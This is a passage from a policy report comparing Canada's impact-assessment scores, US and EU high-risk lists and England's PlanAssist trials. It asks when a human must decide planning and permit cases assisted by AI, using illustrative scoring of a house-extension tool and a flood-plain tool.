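| Explanation | A published account of how the system works | Also individual reasons for a denial or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
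| Training | How to use and explain the system | Same as Level I | Recurring training that includes technical aspects | Same as Level III |
| Monitoring | Scheduled checks on outcomes | Same as Level I | Same as Level I | Same as Level I |
| Approval | Assistant Deputy Minister, a senior official | Assistant Deputy Minister | Deputy Head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

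The important boundary for human review is between Levels II and III. The 2023 text already required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and the draft kept this rule. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), who consulted the directive in November 2026, describe the same requirement in *Law at the Speed of AI*.

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after its fourth review. *Progress on AI in government* says that the changes made systems more transparent, gave senior officials more responsibility, and strengthened testing and monitoring. In its 2024 draft, the Secretariat proposed that departments give notice even at Level I, where the 2023 text required none. It also proposed that an Assistant Deputy Minister approve systems at Levels I and II, which had previously needed no approval under the directive, and that peer reviewers examine the impact assessment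 as well as the system.

The draft also required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and overrides (cases in which a person chose a different outcome from the system's). Departments would use these records to correct faults. At Levels III and IV, the draft had people review each output for "accuracy and appropriateness", which described the reviewer's job more fully than the 2023 text's requirement for "specific human intervention points".

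### Scoring the two planning tools

Suppose a Canadian department ran both example tools and scored them, including the flood-plain tool voluntarily. The points below are illustrative, not the Secretariat's own weights. In this example, each of the eight impact questions with graded answers is worth one point for the mildest answer and four for the most serious.

| Question or area | Extension tool | Flood-plain tool |
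|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Difficult to reverse (3) | Irreversible (4) |
| Duration | Years (3) | Perpetual (4) |
| Rights and freedoms | Little or none (1) | High (3) |
| Equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy | Moderate (2) | Moderate (2) |
| Health and well-being | Little or none (1) | Very high (4) |
| Economic interests | Moderate (2) | Very high (4) |
| Ecosystem | Little or none (1) | Very high (4) |
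| People wrongly included or overlooked | Moderate (2) | Very high (4) |
| Other impact questions | 7 | 15 |
| Project | 8 | 13 |
| System | 6 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 7 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 2 |
| Data | 26 | 14 |
| **Raw score** | **70 (41%, Level II)** | **90 (53%, Level III)** |
| **Score after the 15% deduction** | **59.5 (35%, Level II)** | **76.5 (45%, Level II)** |

On these assumptions, the extension tool is at Level II. It would stay there even if the department made all eight graded answers about harm one step worse, because the score would rise by only eight points, to 46%. Under the directive, the tool could then refuse a two-storey extension by itself, provided the department explained the refusal and staff could override it. The German and South Korean tests would forbid this. In the Canadian questionnaire, whether a system exercises judgement or discretion is one yes-or-no question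 among 65. However, the rule against fettering discretion would still apply, because the directive does not itself give anyone a legal power to automate.

The flood-plain tool scores just above the boundary with Level II. Its department could move it into Level II by softening each of the six gravest answers by one step, for example from "irreversible" to "difficult to reverse". That would lower the raw score to 84 points, just under 50%. Reasonable officials could disagree about several of those answers, so whether a human must make the final decision would depend on who filled in the form.

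The directive describes Level IV effects on communities and ecosystems as irreversible and perpetual, which fits the flood-plain tool better than its description of Level III. But even with every available impact point, the tool would score only 58%. It gets few points for data because it works mostly with terrain, rainfall and housing figures, while the extension tool handles names, addresses, drawings and neighbours' letters.

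### What departments have published

Since 2023, departments have had to publish each assessment before the system launches (Government of Canada, *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2023). The Open Government Portal lists assessments for a veterans' mental health benefit and for recognizing vaccination certificates in ArriveCAN, Canada's border app. According to Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024), the employment and transport agencies and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police have also used the process.

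There seems to be no published assessment of a land-use or environmental permitting system, and no official count of assessments by level, so it is hard to tell how many systems score just below the point where a human must decide. The 2024 draft would have the Secretariat publish an annual summary of what departments report, which might help.

The closest published case to planning may be an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for work permits. The system sorts applications from people already in Canada and makes "positive eligibility determinations", which suggests that it can settle eligibility only in the applicant's favour. A council might copy this design by letting software approve home extensions and sending every possible refusal to an officer. That would protect applicants, but the design is less safe for planning than for immigration because a wrong approval harms the neighbour, who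 in England has no right of appeal.

### Departments score themselves

The most obvious weakness is that departments score their own systems. A department that wants to clear a backlog has a reason to prefer a low score, and many of the answers are matters of opinion, such as whether an economic effect is moderate or high.

The instructions make this worse because a department that does not know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. A team that had never studied flooding downstream could therefore score lower than one that had studied it and found a problem. Teams may also be able to try out answers in private. In an older version of the online form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, answers stayed on the user's own computer, and the government could not access them. A team could have filled in the form several times and published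 only the result it liked.

The government relies mainly on publication and outside review to keep departments' answers honest. Anyone can read the final assessment, and the Secretariat tells departments to be ready to supply evidence for their answers. It also recommends that people from several disciplines complete the form together, and its own staff oversee compliance. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that systems at Levels II, III and IV must undergo peer review.

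These checks are worth having. Karanicolas (2020) complained in *To Err is Human, to Audit Divine* that governments were generally not transparent about how they were introducing automated systems, and a published self-assessment at least gives critics something to dispute. But Level I systems need no peer review, so a department that wrongly scores its system at 25% also avoids the reviewer who might have noticed the mistake.

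During the latest review, the advocacy group AIGS Canada called for continuous monitoring, more human oversight and mandatory safety cases (*AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). It compared these safeguards with those in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one would address the problem of unknown answers, because a department that had not studied downstream flooding could not show that its tool was safe.

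### Mitigation can remove the human decision

The mitigation deduction moves a system with a raw score of about 86 to 99 points from Level III to Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. The flood-plain tool, at 90 points, falls in this range.

The department could earn many of the 62 mitigation points it needs from good practices that would not make an estate on a flood plain any safer, such as privacy assessments and removing identifying details from data.

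The Secretariat says that carrying out the measures required at a given level does not change the level. For example, a department that commissions the peer review required at Level III still has a Level III system unless a new assessment with updated information places it at Level II. But every department should complete a second assessment before launch anyway, and it could then count the measures it had added since the first.

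A department must earn most of the available points to get the deduction, which can never lower a system by more than one level. The deduction also gives departments a reason to plan safeguards early. These are fair arguments for easing some administrative duties, such as who has to approve the system, but they are less convincing for easing the requirement that a human make the decision. An audit trail can help someone find out why a tool recommended the wrong site, but people may already be living there by then. The government could avoid this problem by using the raw score to decide whether a human is required and the reduced score for everything else.

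### Small decisions that add up

The questionnaire is mostly about the effects of an individual decision, but a planning tool contributes to thousands. Suppose the extension tool doesn't account for rainwater running off new roofs and paving. One approval would make almost no difference, but two thousand in a low-lying district could overload the drains, even though the department had honestly answered "little to no impact" for a typical extension.

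The one question on scale concerns the *proportion* of clients whose cases go through the system, not their number. A tool that handles all 20 applications to a small grant scheme gets the same answer as one that handles every householder application in England. The focus on clients is also awkward for planning because, under the directive, notice and explanations go to the client, who would normally be the applicant, and not to the neighbour or to residents downstream.

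The government can point out that the impact level descriptions mention communities and ecosystems as well as individuals. The Secretariat also suggests reviewing an assessment more often when a system handles many cases or affects many people. Departments must monitor outcomes at every impact level. Monitoring might reveal the drainage problem, but only if somebody measured flooding across the district. Checking a sample of approvals one at a time would probably miss it, since each approval could look correct.

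The government considered asking about serious risks more directly. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024), a draft from that autumn, included questions on whether the stakes of the decisions were very high and whether the use appeared on a list of those posing "undue risks" to clients. Neither question appears in the spring 2025 version. If such a list had included zoning land for housing on a flood plain, and had required a human decision for every use on it, a human would have had to make the zoning decision despite the tool's low score for data.

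## Listing high-risk uses: the United States and the European Union

A list of high-risk uses avoids the calculation that moved the flood-plain tool to a lower level in Canada, but much depends on which uses its writers leave out. The US government's list covers its own agencies and the EU's covers both public bodies and companies, but neither mentions land-use planning.

### The "principal basis" test

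*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually called memorandum M-25-21, required federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees those agencies. The memorandum does not bind states, counties or cities, which do most American zoning.

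AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to housing, education, credit, employment and similar programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including high-value property

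The AI output need only be "a" principal basis for a decision, and a decision can have several. If an officer relies equally on a tool's recommendation and a site visit, the tool still qualifies. A use can be high-impact even if a human oversees it. According to a footnote, however, AI can play a part in a sensitive process without its output being a principal basis for the result. That would probably exclude a tool that only finds the relevant policies, but probably not one that recommends refusal to an officer who signs 40 decisions a day. The memorandum does not define "principal", so the agency has to judge.

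To make that judgement easier, the memorandum lists 15 categories in which agencies must presume AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for a decision. They include diagnosing patients, forecasting crime, and deciding on federal loans or access to public housing. The category closest to planning is the design, construction or testing of public infrastructure that would be dangerous if it failed. The list omits zoning, building permits and environmental review, but it is not exhaustive, and the general definition still applies to them.

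The agency itself can rebut the presumption. An "appropriate" official writes down why the use does not meet the definition and notifies the agency's chief AI officer, who can revisit the decision at any time. The agency must publish a summary with its reasons and give OMB the details on request. The presumption does not apply to uses that are not on the list, so an agency that considers its zoning tool harmless does not have to follow this procedure.

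The memorandum's definition of AI also leaves out software that follows only human-written rules. Robodebt's formula would therefore have fallen outside it.

### The seven minimum practices

An agency with a high-impact use must follow seven practices.

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test the AI before use in ways that reflect real conditions, and plan for the risks |
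| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights; get comments from an internal reviewer who did not help develop the system; have an official sign to accept the risk |
| Monitoring | Keep checking for harmful effects and for changes in the system or its setting |
| Training | Train operators to interpret the output and act on it |
| Human oversight | Provide "suitable" oversight, intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable |
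| Remedies | Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

None of these practices clearly requires a person to decide each case, as Canada does at its two upper impact levels. "Suitable" oversight could mean an officer who approves every refusal, or a manager who looks at a monthly sample. The remedies practice involves a person only after the decision is made, which is the weakest way to reserve a decision for a human. However, it is broader than English planning law in one respect, because it covers "individuals affected", which would naturally include a neighbour as well as the applicant.

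An agency's chief AI officer may waive one of the practices for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilot projects are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them.

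Agencies had 365 days to comply. After that, they had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply. The rule is strict, but the memorandum gives the public no right to enforce it, so enforcement depends on agencies and OMB.

### What happened on 3 April 2026

FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. The results varied widely, according to its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

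Among the agencies for which FedScoop gives numbers, the Department of Veterans Affairs had the most high-impact uses to bring into compliance. It filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Labor listed one high-impact use, a program that removes personal information from documents, and a spokesperson said the department had paused or ended anything non-compliant.

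Other agencies had gaps. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the monitoring procedures were unfinished and that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department retired one use, and its inventory had no information about appeals for the other two. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had deployed one high-impact use, which did not yet meet all the requirements.

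Two agencies removed the high-impact label from AI systems, which exempted those systems from all seven practices required for high-impact uses. EPA removed it from a records management system. The Department of Energy removed it from two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had been the department's only deployed high-impact uses.

The new labels may well be correct. An office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, and the laboratory may have been overcautious the first time. But the agencies changed the labels in the same updates in which they had to show compliance, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether they were correcting mistakes or avoiding the requirements. The Department of Energy did not answer FedScoop's questions.

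The Department of Energy also had one of the few waivers in use, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos. The inventory classifies that tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. This looks more like confusion about the rules than evasion.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories and did not reply. Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Still, agencies had plenty of warning. The Office of Management and Budget's 2024 memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which M-25-21 replaced, already required minimum practices for AI that affects rights and safety.

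Three agencies had found no high-impact uses: the National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration. The Small Business Administration arranges loans, which are on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Perhaps it does not rely on AI for them, but readers cannot tell from a count of zero whether an agency has no risky uses or defines risk narrowly.

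Agencies reported these numbers themselves, and a completed inventory field is little evidence of how good the testing was. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, warns that well-funded agencies can build proper safeguards while poorer ones may struggle, including some whose tools most affect low-income people.

### The European list

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets out its main list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which names particular uses within eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and migration. A system outside the named uses is not high-risk under the annex, however dangerous it might be. The European Commission can add uses only within those eight areas, so adding a ninth area for planning would require new legislation.

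In the EU, whether a tool is listed as high-risk depends on the purpose its supplier intends. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement does not change that purpose, so a supplier cannot take a benefits tool off the list by requiring an official to sign each result. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and the draft's examples could change in the final version.

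Article 6(3) of the Act lets a supplier exempt a system from the list if it does only one of four kinds of work:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories
- improving the result of work that a human has already completed
- detecting departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human's assessment unless a person properly reviews it
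- a preparatory task for an assessment

The supplier decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption, documents its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can challenge the decision and fine a supplier that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. A system that profiles people never qualifies.

The draft's examples come from welfare benefits, but they carry over well to planning. A tool that gives a case handler the relevant legal provisions is preparatory. A chatbot that answers legal questions about one applicant's case is high-risk, because its answers shape the decision. A system that makes a specific recommendation on a case can never count as preparatory. By analogy, MHCLG's prototype would probably be preparatory when it only finds policies, but the extension tool would not be, since it exists to recommend approval or refusal.

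Tools that summarise are harder to classify. The Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision if the case handler reviews the relevant information in the original reports. If the same condition applied to PlanAI, officers would have to go back to the residents' submissions. This would use up some of the time the tool had saved, but it would help catch objections the summaries left out.

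Suppliers cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting a tool into harmless parts. The Commission would assess the parts together if their joint output materially influences a decision, for example when one module finds policies, another scores the design and a third drafts the reasons.

### What high-risk status requires

The AI Act divides the duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A council that buys a tool is a deployer. If it builds its own, it is usually both provider and deployer.

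Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The deployer must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them.

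Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment covers who the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets a body reuse parts of its data protection assessment and requires the EU's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire.

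Together these articles go further than the American practices by specifying what an overseer must be able to do and what authority they need. But they contain no general rule that a person must make each decision. Separately from Annex III, EU data protection law limits decisions based solely on automated processing.

### Which duties apply today

EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, correctly lists the AI Act as in force, but Articles 14, 26 and 27 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The main reasons it gives are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities to supervise the rules.

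If a supplier puts a high-risk system meant for public authorities into service before December 2027, the supplier and the authority have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a significant design change brings the duties forward. The cutoff applies to the first unit of that model to go into service. A housing department could therefore install a system in 2029 and still have until August 2030 if another authority had been using the same unchanged model since before December 2027.

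For now, a European planning authority has only a few duties under the Act. It may not use the practices the Act bans. It must take measures to support its staff in understanding AI, but the Omnibus makes clear that it need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Suppliers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine. This would cover a chatbot that answers homeowners' questions about extensions.

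### Two possible routes into Annex III

A planning tool might come under Annex III as critical infrastructure or as an essential public service.

The infrastructure entry covers safety components used in managing and operating digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission would include a system that uses live water levels to manage locks during a flood, and one that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. Both help to run existing infrastructure, and the Commission would count them only if a member state has formally identified the operator as critical.

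The flood-plain tool does not fit the critical infrastructure category, for several reasons. It helps to choose sites for houses, not to operate a water supply, and a planning authority is unlikely to be a critical operator for this purpose. The draft also excludes systems that only inform or optimise. Housing land is not one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, even though the Omnibus treats a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, as a bad flood recommendation certainly could.

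Road planning comes a little closer to counting as high-risk, because the EU's definition of essential road services includes some aspects of planning the network. But a tool that chose a route for a new road would qualify only if it directly protected the physical safety of the infrastructure, and most route-planning software does not.

Even if the flood-plain tool qualified as critical infrastructure, the authority would not have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, because article 27 exempts tools in that category. The people who might live on the flood plain would not have the safeguard that seems to suit their case best.

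The second route covers systems that decide whether a person is eligible for essential public benefits and services. The Commission includes applications for social housing, so a tool that decides who gets a council flat is high-risk, but one that decides where to build the flats is not. Planning permission does not fit this category easily, because it is a permission to use land rather than a benefit that a person depends on. Many applicants are also companies, whose applications the entry does not cover.

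One could argue that a ground-floor bedroom is "necessary" for a disabled child to participate fully in society, which is close to the Act's explanation of an essential service. But in recital 9 of the Omnibus, the European Union's lawmakers seem to have assumed that tools that score applications for "public permits or licences" are generally not high-risk. The recital discusses bias in AI systems beyond the high-risk ones and gives these tools as its example, while recognising that they can restrict people's rights. A recital explains a law without creating duties, so this is good evidence of what lawmakers assumed, but it does not settle whether these tools are high-risk.

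The Omnibus allows but does not require a council to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to check a permit tool for bias, under strict conditions.

Annex III also covers AI that assists judges. If a neighbour challenged a planning permission in court, a tool that helped the judge apply the law could be high-risk, even though the tool that recommended granting it was not.

### Permits and environmental review in the United States

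Before US federal agencies approve pipelines, power lines or projects on federal land, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires them to review and document the environmental effects. AI already helps with this work. The Department of Energy started PermitAI in 2023 with one of its laboratories to speed up environmental reviews of infrastructure projects. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI* describes how slow and costly it is to gather the documents for these reviews, which may also involve laws on endangered species, clean water and historic places. An Interior Department order on AI covers permitting and credits the technology with "streamlined environmental reviews", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*.

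It is unclear whether any agency classes these tools as high-impact. None of the high-impact uses that FedScoop describes involves permits or environmental review, but FedScoop does not mention Interior or say what the one high-impact use at NASA and the one at EPA do.

The principal-basis test would probably cover some of PermitAI's functions and not others. Finding old environmental studies only supports a decision. But a tool could also recommend whether a new project belongs to a class that agencies exempt from detailed review. If officials relied on that recommendation, the project might never be studied closely, and an error could affect health and safety.

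The tools most like the extension tool are outside federal policy, and a state or city that runs one has no duties under M-25-21. Mondaq's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, a reprint of the same law firm's article, mentions a California project on permits for rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires.

### Both tools under both lists

Suppose a US federal agency and a planning authority in an EU country each ran the two example tools, and the EU's high-risk duties already applied.

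| Question | Extension tool | Flood-plain tool |
|---|---|---|
| On the US presumed list? | No | No |
| Within the US general definition? | Doubtful | Probably, through health and safety, if officials rely on its site list |
| Result in the US | Probably no extra duties | Probably all seven practices, though a human need not decide |
| On the EU list? | Probably not | Almost certainly not |
| Result in the EU | No high-risk duties | No high-risk duties |

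It is unclear whether the extension tool is high-impact in the US. A refusal has a clear legal effect, but the tool qualifies only if that effect is on one of the six listed interests. A family that cannot enlarge its kitchen has not lost "access to housing", but a family that cannot adapt its house for a wheelchair might have. The tool's classification could therefore depend on who applies, although the agency has to classify it before anyone applies.

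In the US, the specific entries do not cover the flood-plain tool, but the general definition is broad enough to include it. The EU has no such catch-all, so its high-risk duties do not apply to this tool, even though it has the most serious possible consequences.

### Lists compared with scores

In clear cases, a list gives more certainty than a questionnaire. A supplier of software for allocating social housing knows from the start that this use is on the EU list and can design the system accordingly. A Canadian department has to answer more than a hundred questions before it knows how its system is classified. But both lists also require a judgement about whether the output is a principal basis for a decision or only preparation for one. Officials can skew this judgement as easily as they can skew answers to a questionnaire.

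Lists also tend to leave out the same kinds of harm. Most entries concern people who ask the state for something or whom the state investigates. A zoning plan harms people through the place where they live, often years later, including many who have not moved there yet. A questionnaire can at least cover lasting and environmental effects for any kind of system, as Canada's does, even if those answers have little effect on the result.

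Both methods give departments an incentive to relabel systems. With scores, a department can slightly understate the risk in several answers and drop one level, but some duties usually remain. With a list, changing one label can remove every duty, as happened with the two Copilot tools. European suppliers can do something similar when they describe a system's purpose. A company could market the extension tool as "policy search" and leave the recommendation as an optional feature, although the Commission's rule on combined systems should cover the more obvious attempts.

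Relabelling is easier to see under a list than under a score. FedScoop could spot the American changes by comparing two published inventories, whereas a Canadian team may be able to try different answers in private. The US approach of combining named uses with a general definition therefore seems better than either a closed list or a score alone. It would work better if someone outside the agency had to approve removing a use from the list, and if agencies had to publish their reasons for deciding that a planning tool was not high-impact.

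A list works well for the flood-plain tool because every decision to put housing on a flood plain deserves close attention. Home extensions are harder to list because most are harmless but a few matter a great deal to a neighbour. Including them all would cover hundreds of thousands of applications a year in England alone.

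## The view that a human should decide every application

Supporters of the third view want a planning officer to decide every application, whether it is for a porch or a tower block. AI may read, check and summarise applications, and even recommend a decision. This approach needs no list of reserved decisions, and it doesn't depend on somebody classifying a tool correctly, as scores and lists do.

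In June 2026 the UK government promised that in England a qualified planning officer would review and approve every assessment by its new AI tool, PlanAssist, before any decision was made. MHCLG had been testing a prototype of the tool with three councils under the name Augmented Planning Decisions.

### Why keep no list

If a council must assign an officer to every case, it cannot avoid the requirement by changing a classification. Under tiered rules, a Canadian department can drop an impact level by softening a few answers, and a US agency can escape seven duties by changing one label.

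The rule also helps with applications that look simple but aren't. An extension with its own front door and electricity meter may be intended as a separate home, but the application arrives on the same form as any other extension. If householder applications were on a list of those exempt from human review, it would go through unchecked, whereas an officer who opens every file might notice the problem.

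Supporters also argue that human decisions keep planning accountable, because a neighbour who loses light can ask which officer approved the extension and why. Engin and colleagues make the same argument for their non-delegable core, but supporters of this view apply it to certificates of lawfulness as well as housing estates.

Another argument for this view is local judgement. MHCLG says officers will remain responsible for applying knowledge of the local context and weighing effects on people's homes. An officer who has visited the street may know that the neighbour's kitchen is the only room that gets winter sun, a fact the applicant's drawings are unlikely to show.

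Deciding every application takes a lot of officers' time, and planning departments are already slow. Chris Williamson, president of the Royal Institute of British Architects, told MHCLG that 80% of architects' practices had significant delays because of planning backlogs, and that over 10% had abandoned projects. AI is supposed to take over enough of officers' routine work that they can keep deciding every application.

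### How PlanAssist handles an application

Google Cloud won the contract to build the tool after bidders spent two weeks making working prototypes. According to Dezeen (2026), it beat AtkinsRéalis UK, Cognizant, Endava and PA Consulting, and the contract runs until May 2028, with a possible one-year extension. MHCLG is paying £8.2 million. Google DeepMind and the British AI company Faculty are developing the tool with the government and the councils.

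Larter and Thacker's *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (2026), from Google DeepMind, and Maltby and Leow's *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system* (2026), from Faculty, are the developers' accounts of what their AI system does. Suppose a homeowner applies for a two-storey extension beside a neighbour's kitchen window.

1. The tool extracts the main facts from the application, compares them with local maps and points out gaps, such as a missing measurement. The officer sees all this on one screen.
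2. It finds the national and local policies that apply, makes a first assessment of whether the extension complies with each, and cites the passages it relied on.
3. It reads the letters from neighbours and from the bodies that the council consults, and summarises their main objections.
4. It recommends that the officer accept the application, accept it with conditions or decline it.
5. It drafts the officer's report, including the reasons and any proposed conditions.
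6. It keeps a record of its work at every step, so that somebody can later trace how the assessment came about.

The official descriptions left unclear whether PlanAssist recommends an outcome, but Maltby and Leow say that it does, in the fourth step. PlanAssist is therefore close to a real version of the extension tool.

Maltby and Leow say that officers can open each analysis to see what information the system used, and can add to, amend or overrule any recommendation. Larter and Thacker add that officers can edit the reasoning. In principle, these powers are close to what the EU will require for high-risk systems.

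The third step may be harder to check than the others. Maltby and Leow report that councils receive more objections than ever and that AI tools now generate some of them, so PlanAssist may summarise letters that another AI wrote. Urbanist Architecture's *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026), by a London practice that prepares applications, warns that a summary could favour polished wording and miss a valid but badly worded concern. The neighbour with the kitchen window might send two handwritten lines about the dark, while someone across the road sends four pages of policy references about parking. An officer who reads only the summary may not learn which objection matters more.

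### Extract and the old records

PlanAssist needs reliable information about each site, and much of that is still on paper. MHCLG's *Extract* (2026) describes decades of records in scanned PDFs and archived maps, which each authority has organised differently. The records cover conservation areas, Tree Preservation Orders and Article 4 Directions, which withdraw the right to make certain changes without planning permission. Extract turns these records into data. MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026) announced that every planning authority in England now has free access to it.

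The UK Government expects Extract to save the average council around 255 hours of work, down from more than 500, after trials with 20 authorities. It also says officers nationally spend an estimated 250,000 hours a year checking old documents by hand. MHCLG's *Coverage of AI planning tools announcement* (2026) repeats a press report that Extract will save all 250,000 hours. But 255 hours at each of England's 317 councils comes to about 81,000 hours. The remaining savings would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from quicker checks on each application once the data exists.

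Errors in this data could undermine the promise that a human decides. Suppose Extract misreads the edge of a tree order, so that a protected oak falls just outside it. PlanAssist would not flag the oak, and the officer would decide from a wrong map and approve an extension whose foundations cut through the oak's roots. Urbanist Architecture points out more generally that a missing entry does not prove there is no restriction, and that a council with access to Extract may not have digitised or checked its records.

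The UK government's Incubator for AI, which built Extract, plans to publish the code by the end of 2026, according to *Innovation and prototyping*, also from the government. Outsiders could then study the method, though they would still have to compare a council's data with the original maps to find a misplaced tree.

### What the trials timed

Trials of PlanAssist began in May 2026 in Barnet, Camden and Dorset. All three councils volunteered, and MHCLG chose them because their areas and computer systems differ. The target was to cut the time for an average householder application from eight weeks to four.

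By the end of October there was a result to announce, but descriptions of it differ. Larter and Thacker report that PlanAssist reduces householder assessment times by "up to 58%". According to Urbanist Architecture, the government says that early testing cut the time spent on key planning tasks by 58%, and Google describes the figure as a reduction in average officer time. If 58% was the maximum among several councils rather than the average, the typical saving was smaller.

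The trial measured officers' working time, but the target is for how many weeks applicants wait. If an officer spends five hours on an extension over eight weeks, a 58% cut saves just under three hours. The application still has to wait for neighbours, who normally get 21 days to comment, and perhaps for revised drawings or a manager's signature. The saving could shorten the wait considerably if applications spend most of their time in a queue for a busy officer. The result is therefore consistent with four-week decisions, but it doesn't show that any council has achieved one.

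It is unclear how many applications the councils timed, what they compared them with, or whether the 58% allows for time spent checking and correcting the tool's work. The comparison matters because officers may overestimate how long cases used to take. A matched group of cases handled without the tool would be a fairer baseline.

There seems to be no published figure for accuracy or for how often officers override recommendations. This is a serious gap for a view that relies on officers to catch mistakes. Maltby and Leow count 326,200 applications, 70% of them householder applications for small works. If every council in England used a tool for all its householder applications, and the tool recommended the wrong outcome in 1% of cases, about 2,300 applications a year would be affected. The number wrongly decided would depend on how often officers rejected those recommendations.

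MHCLG reports that planners who have started testing it see it as a "job satisfaction tool" as well as an efficient one. But these planners work for councils that asked to take part, and their satisfaction doesn't show that the tool is accurate.

### From 3 councils to 15

In June, MHCLG planned to add nine councils if the first tests went well, and the government's press release allowed for up to ten. MHCLG eventually added 12, and GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) gives the same number. Urbanist Architecture lists the new councils as Ashford, Bristol, Cumberland, Lambeth, Newcastle, North Lincolnshire, Nottingham, Redbridge, Rochdale, South Gloucestershire, Stoke-on-Trent and Westminster. They will join in three groups during a 12-month phase that uses live applications.

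The government intends to offer PlanAssist to every council in England by the end of 2027, subject to further testing, and councils will be free to decline it. MHCLG's earlier timetable was less definite, as its June press release gave the national rollout as "by 2027" in one place and starting "from 2027" in another. MHCLG also wrote that any wider rollout would depend on the evidence.

The new timetable leaves little time to act on that evidence. A 12-month phase announced at the end of October 2026 will finish about two months before the national deadline. If the live applications reveal a fault in how the tool handles daylight, the government will have to fix it quickly, delay the rollout or go ahead anyway.

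### The London Assembly and Highland Council

Five of the 15 councils are London boroughs. The Planning and Regeneration Committee of the London Assembly, an elected body that scrutinises the Mayor, is investigating how planners in the capital use AI, according to the Assembly's *How is AI being used in planning in London?* (2026). In late November, the Assembly's *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026) announced that the investigation would continue.

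Before the national scheme of delegation took effect, the London Assembly passed a motion against letting officers alone decide applications such as home extensions. Its members wanted elected councillors to keep a role. For them, it may not be enough that a human decides if that human is an officer whom residents cannot vote out.

Highland Council, in the north of Scotland, has a written rule that AI will not make planning decisions. Unlike the English promise, this rule comes from the authority that decides residents' applications, so they can hold that authority to it. But the rule does not by itself stop AI from recommending decisions. An officer could sign a refusal drafted by AI without breaking the rule as worded.

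### What the English promise requires

The English promise comes in several versions, and some ask much more of the officer than others.

| Who made the promise | What it says | Could an officer keep it by signing without checking? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Government, in the main text of its June release | A qualified officer reviews and approves every assessment before any decision | No, if "reviews" has its ordinary meaning |
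| UK Government, in the notes to the same release | People remain the final decision-makers | Arguably yes |
| MHCLG | An officer will always be involved in the process | Yes |
| Marc Waner, Faculty's chief executive, in the June release | Humans keep the final sign-off | Yes |
| Larter and Thacker, in June | The officer reviews every line the tool generates | No |

Only the first and last versions of this view call for human review, since the others ask only for a person's signature. None of them is law, though the national scheme of delegation partly supports them by requiring an officer to decide householder applications.

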